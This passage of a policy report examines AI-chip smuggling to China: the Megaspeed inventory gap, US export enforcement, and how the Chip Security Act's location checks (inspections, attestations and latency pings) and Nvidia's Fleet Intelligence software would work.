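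Nvidia's staff saw tens of thousands fewer chips at Megaspeed's data centres than the company had imported, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* adds that the staff saw only a few thousand of the Blackwell chips.

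The gap does not show that the missing chips went to China. They could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, or Megaspeed could have resold them legally. Recent deliveries explain only part of the gap, because most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its findings. Operators have a strong reason to use such expensive equipment quickly, but shortages of power or data-centre space can cause long delays.

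Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When more of its records became public in December 2026, Nvidia responded that its "policy is to comply" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*), but that does not explain where the chips went.

Reuters obtained records of about $13.3 billion in agreements involving Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total does not measure sales because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. One customer, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, had two refundable deposits totalling $3.6 billion. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded orders from Aivres, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. These orders included about 3,450 servers with H100s and more than 3,000 with H200s.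 Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licences.

Renting computing power to Alibaba may have been legal, because US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips in other countries. Megaspeed's ownership could be a bigger legal problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still applies. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If the company had a Chinese parent, unlicensed exports to it would have broken US rules even if the chips never left Malaysia.

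In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The server maker Gigabyte said that a GB300 rack in Shanghai was a sample it had shipped to Malaysia under licence in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack reached China. It is much stronger evidence of diversion than an inventory gap is, but it holds only 72 GPUs, so it cannot account for tens of thousands of missing chips.

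Megaspeed has not been convicted, but the US government has imposed sanctions on it over the risk of diversion. Bridge Data Centres ended its contract with the company at a Malaysian site and gave the 68.4 megawatts of power capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

### Has enforcement worked?

BIS has gained resources since the Financial Times report. Gerut reported in May 2026 that Congress had approved an extra $44 million for it to combat illicit technology exports. The administration had also requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 financial year, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the previous 12 months. Most of this came from Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Cadence,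 which makes chip-design software, so the total is a poor measure of action against AI-chip smuggling.

The number of prosecutions is also a poor guide to whether smuggling has fallen. Investigations often take years, and most shipments in the main US cases took place before the newspaper's report. More cases could mean more smuggling, better detection or both.

New rules for transit countries came about 14 months after the September 2025 date that officials had been considering that July. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 19 November 2026, sets a licence requirement for Thailand and also covers Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts sales to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that exporters meet reporting requirements.

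The delay mattered because smugglers could avoid a licence application by giving a false destination. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid because exports there did not need a licence at the time. In a June 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, cited press reports that Nvidia chips had also reached Alibaba through a Thai company, OBON. Exporters to these countries must now apply for a licence unless the exemption applies, so BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave. But smugglers could still lie on an application or set up a US company to qualify for the exemption.

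The November rule also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing such companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule could close a legal alternative to smuggling, so some Chinese customers may become more willing to buy smuggled chips.

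Chinese grey-market prices are a more recent indication of what enforcement has achieved. The price of an eight-chip B300 server more than doubled between late 2025 and the Financial Times's 2026 survey of traders. Scarcer supply could explain the increase, but so could stronger demand for AI computing.

Between late 2025 and April 2026, the Chinese price rose by three-quarters and its premium over the US price grew from about 15% to 80%, which implies that the US price rose by only about a tenth. Growing worldwide demand should have raised prices in both countries, so most of the increase in China must have had causes specific to China. The crackdown is a plausible cause, especially as the Supermicro arrests came in March. But demand may also have grown faster in China, and the customs hold on H200s left some buyers looking for other chips.

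Falling server sales would point to scarcer supply and rising sales to stronger demand, but smugglers do not publish sales figures. The price evidence suggests that enforcement has made smuggled servers harder to obtain, although traders were still offering them in 2026. The higher premium makes the servers more expensive for Chinese buyers, but it also increases the profit on each one delivered.

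## Would checking where chips are stop the smuggling?

The schemes in the US indictments worked partly because suppliers could not easily tell where a server was after delivery. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require exporters to check. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the House version a week later, according to the U.S. Congress record. The Financial Times published its findings more than two months later, so they did not prompt the bill.

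### What exporters would have to do

The bill covers advanced AI chips, including the H100, H200 and B200, and the computers that contain them. It applies to exports to any foreign country, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country. The main duties have changed since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal background, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the House bill, offered another version that June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)).

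| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks begin | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year | Within one year |
| Type of check | Location verification | Any reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone to a banned destination | The same, as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | On credible information of diversion or tampering | Whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require the same reports |
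| Study of stronger checks | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger checks | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Most of these changes weakened the bill, but the March reporting rule is stricter than the original in one respect. Under the 2025 text, an exporter had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, which gave it little reason to look. Under the March text, a missing confirmation is enough to require a report, once the exporter has had reasonable time to investigate or repair the check. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

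Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That is possible, but the change came before the association's public opposition in March 2026. A draft dated 15 July 2025, nine days before the Financial Times report, already allowed a year and listed inspections and company statements as alternatives to electronic checks (U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025)).

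The June version also limits the bill to products for data centres and excludes ordinary processors and network switches. It would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

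### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The committee replaced the bill's original text with a new one, according to the House record reproduced in Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that their chips would not reach the Chinese military, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* traces the bill partly to a congressional report on the use of Nvidia chips by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

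Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga had prepared a similar amendment to the previous year's NDAA in August 2025, without success (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). In July 2026, senators prepared to add the bill and two other chip bills to their version of the NDAA (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The House passed its own version of the NDAA on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

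The bill's prospects improved in November, after reports that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought Congress was now more likely to act, although one advocate said supporters still had to win over the White House. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his was the last approval congressional negotiators needed.

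The bill was close to passage but not yet law. Negotiators expected to release the final NDAA text within days, and until they did, nobody outside the talks could be sure which deadlines and reporting duties had survived. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

### Inspections, attestations and pings

Huizenga's office described the bill as requiring "technical security measures" (Office of Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*), and FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) used the same phrase. The bill's text is looser. It lists three methods and lets Commerce approve others, and some methods that would meet its requirements involve no technology in the chip.

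An on-site inspector visits the declared address and counts the machines. This works with any chip, but dummy servers can fool the inspector, as they allegedly fooled Supermicro's own compliance team. An inspector who switched on each machine and checked the identification data from its chips would have been much harder to fool.

The second method is attestation, a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for. Under the June text, the statement must come from a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it has kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia could certify this, but a server maker that has sold its machines to a Malaysian buyer could not honestly do so.

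The third method, a ping, measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known location. In a typical design, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server checks the signature and the response time. The random number stops anyone from preparing an answer in advance. The signature shows that the answer came from that chip, so a dummy server or a moved serial-number sticker would not pass.

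A server can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, is well within that range. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could use a computer in Malaysia to forward the server's request to a chip in Shanghai, but the reply would still arrive too late. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key or tamper with the software that uses it.

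A fast reply can establish that a chip is roughly where it should be, but a slow one proves much less. A delay of 40 milliseconds is consistent with any distance up to 4,000 kilometres, so the chip could be in Shanghai, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network or an indirect cable route. A chip may also fail to reply because it is in storage, under repair or behind a firewall. A slow or missing reply therefore only gives investigators a reason to look.

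The method also needs servers in the right places. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip's reply to a server there could rule out China only if it arrived within about 1.5 milliseconds. Ordinary network equipment can add more delay than that. For chips in northern Vietnam, exporters might have to combine pings with inspections.

### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia is the bill's biggest opponent, according to a former congressional staff member quoted in The Straits Times. Its best-known objection concerns back doors, which are hidden ways into a system, and kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that such features would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with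 built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

Supporters reply that the bill does not require either feature. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a set area) or a physical change to the hardware. A ping needs none of these, since the chip only has to send a reply.

The original May 2025 bill gave Nvidia more reason for concern. It told Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate. A kill switch would fit that description. The June version drops this part of the study. It would not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it would not expressly forbid that either. An explicit ban would better address Nvidia's concern.

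Location checks also carry a security risk, because any software that answers messages from outside a data centre gives attackers a target. Operators of sensitive systems may not want their chips connected to an outside server at all, so inspections or attestations may suit them better. Commerce would have to examine whether stronger checks create new vulnerabilities, but only in the later study, after the first checks were already in force.

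### Can it be done, and at what cost?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had responded to the proposals in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) also argues that existing technology is good enough, but GeoComply sells location technology and would benefit if the bill passed.

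The two sides may be applying different standards. Measuring a reply from a cooperative data centre is straightforward. It is much harder to build a system that works across hundreds of thousands of chips, rarely raises false alarms and withstands a well-funded smuggler, and nobody has publicly shown one working at that scale. But the bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and it allows inspections where pings are impractical, so the association's objection is a better argument against making pings compulsory everywhere than against the bill as a whole.

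The Information Technology Industry Council, another group that includes Nvidia, argues that the chip measures could harm American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Foreign customers might prefer a supplier that does not report on them to Washington. Supporters argue that reliable checks could allow the US government to approve larger shipments to countries it now regards as risky. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend such relaxations but would not have to grant any.

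The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would require BIS to add the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (CBO 2026). That figure excludes what chip companies and their customers would spend on inspections, software and record-keeping, which would make up most of the cost.

### Is the bill too weak?

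Rehman supports the bill's aim but objects that it requires only "periodic" inspections, which could be announced in advance. With enough notice, a data centre could move equipment before the inspectors arrived, or prepare dummies as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Commerce could require unannounced visits in its regulations, but the quoted text does not require it to.

Rehman also objects to the timetable. If the NDAA became law in December 2026, the first checks might not begin until December 2027, more than two and a half years after B200 servers went on sale in China. Stronger checks could take until December 2030, and by then the B200 will probably be several generations old. These dates are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster, but it would have to consult the public, industry and other departments.

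### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025, a week after the Financial Times report, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 chip. The US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control.

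The complaint shows how location checks could reduce Nvidia's sales even if they contain no kill switch. The bill applies to exports to every country, so it would also cover H200s that Nvidia sold in China under licence. Chinese customers would have to accept an American check on their equipment, although Commerce could choose a different method for China. Some would probably refuse, and Beijing would have another reason to recommend domestic chips.

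It is harder to say how many sales Nvidia would lose because of the bill itself. The regulator raised its concerns before the bill had a committee vote, and Chinese customs officers later held up H200s when no such law was in force, so China's government was evidently willing to restrict Nvidia's sales without one. When its embassy in Washington criticised the three chip bills in July 2026, the statement Chow quoted was about damage to global supply chains and did not mention back doors. Nvidia may have more to lose in other countries, where governments are not trying to replace its chips but may still dislike American monitoring.

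### Nvidia's own requirement

On 1 December 2026, news outlets reported that Nvidia would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips in data centres. In December 2025, Nvidia had described a monitoring service of this kind as optional software that customers would install themselves. Reuters reported at the time that the service could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The new requirement weakens the argument that location checks are infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

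Nvidia's policy can take effect without Congress or a new regulation, but it covers only cloud providers. The bill would also cover chips exported to trading companies that resell servers, and to universities and manufacturers with their own data centres. Nvidia can change its policy at any time, while an exporter that broke the law would face penalties under the Export Control Reform Act.

The service Nvidia described in 2025 sends data to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can also see it. The US government would normally have to ask for the data or rely on Nvidia to report a problem. The bill would instead let Commerce collect location records itself and require companies to supply them. Some foreign customers may prefer Nvidia's arrangement for that reason, but it relies on Nvidia to check customers whose orders it wants to keep.

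Neither system can reliably track a chip after an illegal resale. The new owner has no reason to install Fleet Intelligence and can disconnect the chip from any outside server. Nvidia would see that a chip had stopped reporting from Malaysia, but might not learn that it was now in Shanghai. But if a large group of chips stopped reporting, that would be a warning sign, and Nvidia would find it hard to justify selling more to that customer without an explanation.

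### Applying both to the 2025 trade

The trade reported in 2025 began with buyers who hid the chips' real destination when they ordered them. Neither system would have exposed this at the time, because the chips had not yet shipped. Exporters would still have had to check each buyer's ownership, finances and data-centre capacity.

The bill would have been more useful at the next step, the journey through Southeast Asia. If it had been in force with compulsory pings and the March reporting rule, servers repacked in Malaysia or Thailand would have failed to respond, and the exporter would have had to tell BIS. Fleet Intelligence would have given Nvidia a similar warning only if the buyer was one of the cloud providers it covered. The software seems best suited to customers like Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Pings could have narrowed the search for Megaspeed's missing chips to those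 that did not respond, but would not have proved that the chips were in China.

The speed of the smuggling would have limited the benefit of location checks. In the Supermicro case, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers were allegedly diverted within a few weeks. If an exporter had a month to investigate a missing reply, the whole batch could have reached China before BIS heard about it. The checks would have helped more against repeat orders. The Southeast Asian company in that case kept ordering servers for two years, and an early warning could have stopped the later orders.

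Smugglers who bought chips inside the United States would have been harder to catch. The bill's June text does not apply to chips on American soil, and the Operation Gatekeeper defendants allegedly disguised theirs before export. Smugglers who disguise their shipments will not arrange location checks for them. The bill would help in such cases only if Nvidia built the same check into every chip, including those for American customers, and somebody monitored the replies.

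Distributors in China advertised the servers openly, so the main difficulty for investigators was finding out who had supplied them. If Commerce had kept the optional record of chips and users, investigators could have used the serial number of one B200 on sale at Gate of the Era to trace its last declared owner. Fleet Intelligence could have done the same for a chip that a participating cloud provider had once registered. Neither system would have stopped the server from working for its Chinese buyer.
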